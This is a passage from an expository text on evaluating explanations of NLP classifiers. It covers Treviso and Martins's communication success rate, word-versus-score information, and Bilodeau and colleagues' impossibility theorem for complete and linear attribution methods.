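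Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, replaced the person with a second model. An explainer picks a few words from the text and sends them, without scores, to a "layperson", which is a simple linear classifier. The layperson has to name the label that the original classifier gave, whether or not it was right. The communication success rate is the share of inputs on which it succeeds:

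$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))\,\big]$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $E$ the explainer and $L$ the layperson. The classifiers were again recurrent networks. Treviso and Martins found that words chosen by attention conveyed the label better than words chosen by gradients or by erasing inputs. In Serrano and Smith's deletion tests, though, gradients did better than attention. Words can evidently convey a label well without being the ones whose removal changes it.

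The formula also shows a weakness. Because the explainer knows the label, it could send "the" for positive and "of" for negative, and the layperson would soon learn the code. To prevent this, Treviso and Martins banned such common words and hid the classifier's label from the explainer most of the time when they trained the explainer and layperson together. But if the classifier calls a mixed review positive, the explainer can still send "charming" and leave out "dull", whichever word the classifier relied on.

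### Words or scores

A reader who sees "meaningful" at the top of a ranking will guess that the label was positive because they know what the word means, and a shuffled list of the same words would support the guess just as well. In Treviso and Martins's figures for SST, a bag-of-words model of the kind they use as the layperson gets 82.5% of the true labels from the full text, and the classifier gets 86.2%. The two must therefore agree on at least 68.7% of reviews, even without an explanation.

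One could test what the scores add by hiding the words and showing a reader only "token 1, token 2, token 3", with ranks in one version and signed amounts in another. For a two-class linear head, a reader given the signed amounts and the bias could add them up and get every label right, but a reader given only the ranks by size would have to guess, as the four-token example showed. Where the ranking is the same for both classes, as with attention rollout, even the full list of scores would not help.

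Hase and Bansal, and Treviso and Martins, let their readers see words. So does *Proto-lm* (2023), in which annotators were better at reproducing a language model's outputs on SST-2 and QNLI when given similar training examples than when given a random baseline. These results show that explanations can carry information about the label, but not how much of that information comes from the ranking.

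### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask when anyone could infer a model's behaviour from attributions alone. Their result covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as an empty input or the training data. The method need only be linear for models in which the features don't interact.

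An invented example with a single feature shows the difficulty. Model $f$ outputs $x$. Model $g$ climbs from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls in a straight line and reaches 1 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both outputs rise from 0 to 1 overall, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The attribution is positive either way and doesn't reveal which model we have. (The gradient does, since it is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$.)

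The general argument treats reading an attribution as a statistical test. Suppose a reader who sees attributions $\phi$ concludes with probability $h(\phi)$ that the model is decreasing. If an increasing and a decreasing model share the same $\phi$, the reader is right about the increasing model with probability $1 - h(\phi)$ and about the decreasing one with probability $h(\phi)$. These probabilities sum to 1, so the reader's average accuracy across the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every complete and linear method, provided that the baseline includes values some way from the input and the class of possible models contains piecewise linear functions like $g$, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

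In general, therefore, a positive attribution doesn't imply that more of the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect, though attributions are commonly read both ways. The "bittersweet" example shows the second mistake in practice, but only by analogy, because LIME isn't among the complete and linear methods named in the paper.

This applies less clearly to deleting words. The proof assumes continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values. Replacing a word seems to meet that condition, since a position in BERT's input can hold any of 30,000 tokens, but deleting one may not, since there are only two values, keep and delete.

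The theorem is also about the worst case over all models in the class. Attributions alone can't guarantee an answer, but a method may still work well on the BERT classifiers that people actually train. One has to test this separately for each question. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where most attribution methods do give the right answer, or to gradients when the question concerns a tiny change. It also doesn't rule out finding the answer directly by changing the input and running the model.

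Testing the deletion of a single word directly takes one run of the model. A 20-token review needs 20 runs to test every single deletion and 190 to test every pair, but over a million to test every subset, so searching beyond small sets requires some idea of where to start. A ranking can suggest which deletions to try first, and running the model then shows whether they change the label. In review A, deleting single tokens in ranked order changes the label on the second run.
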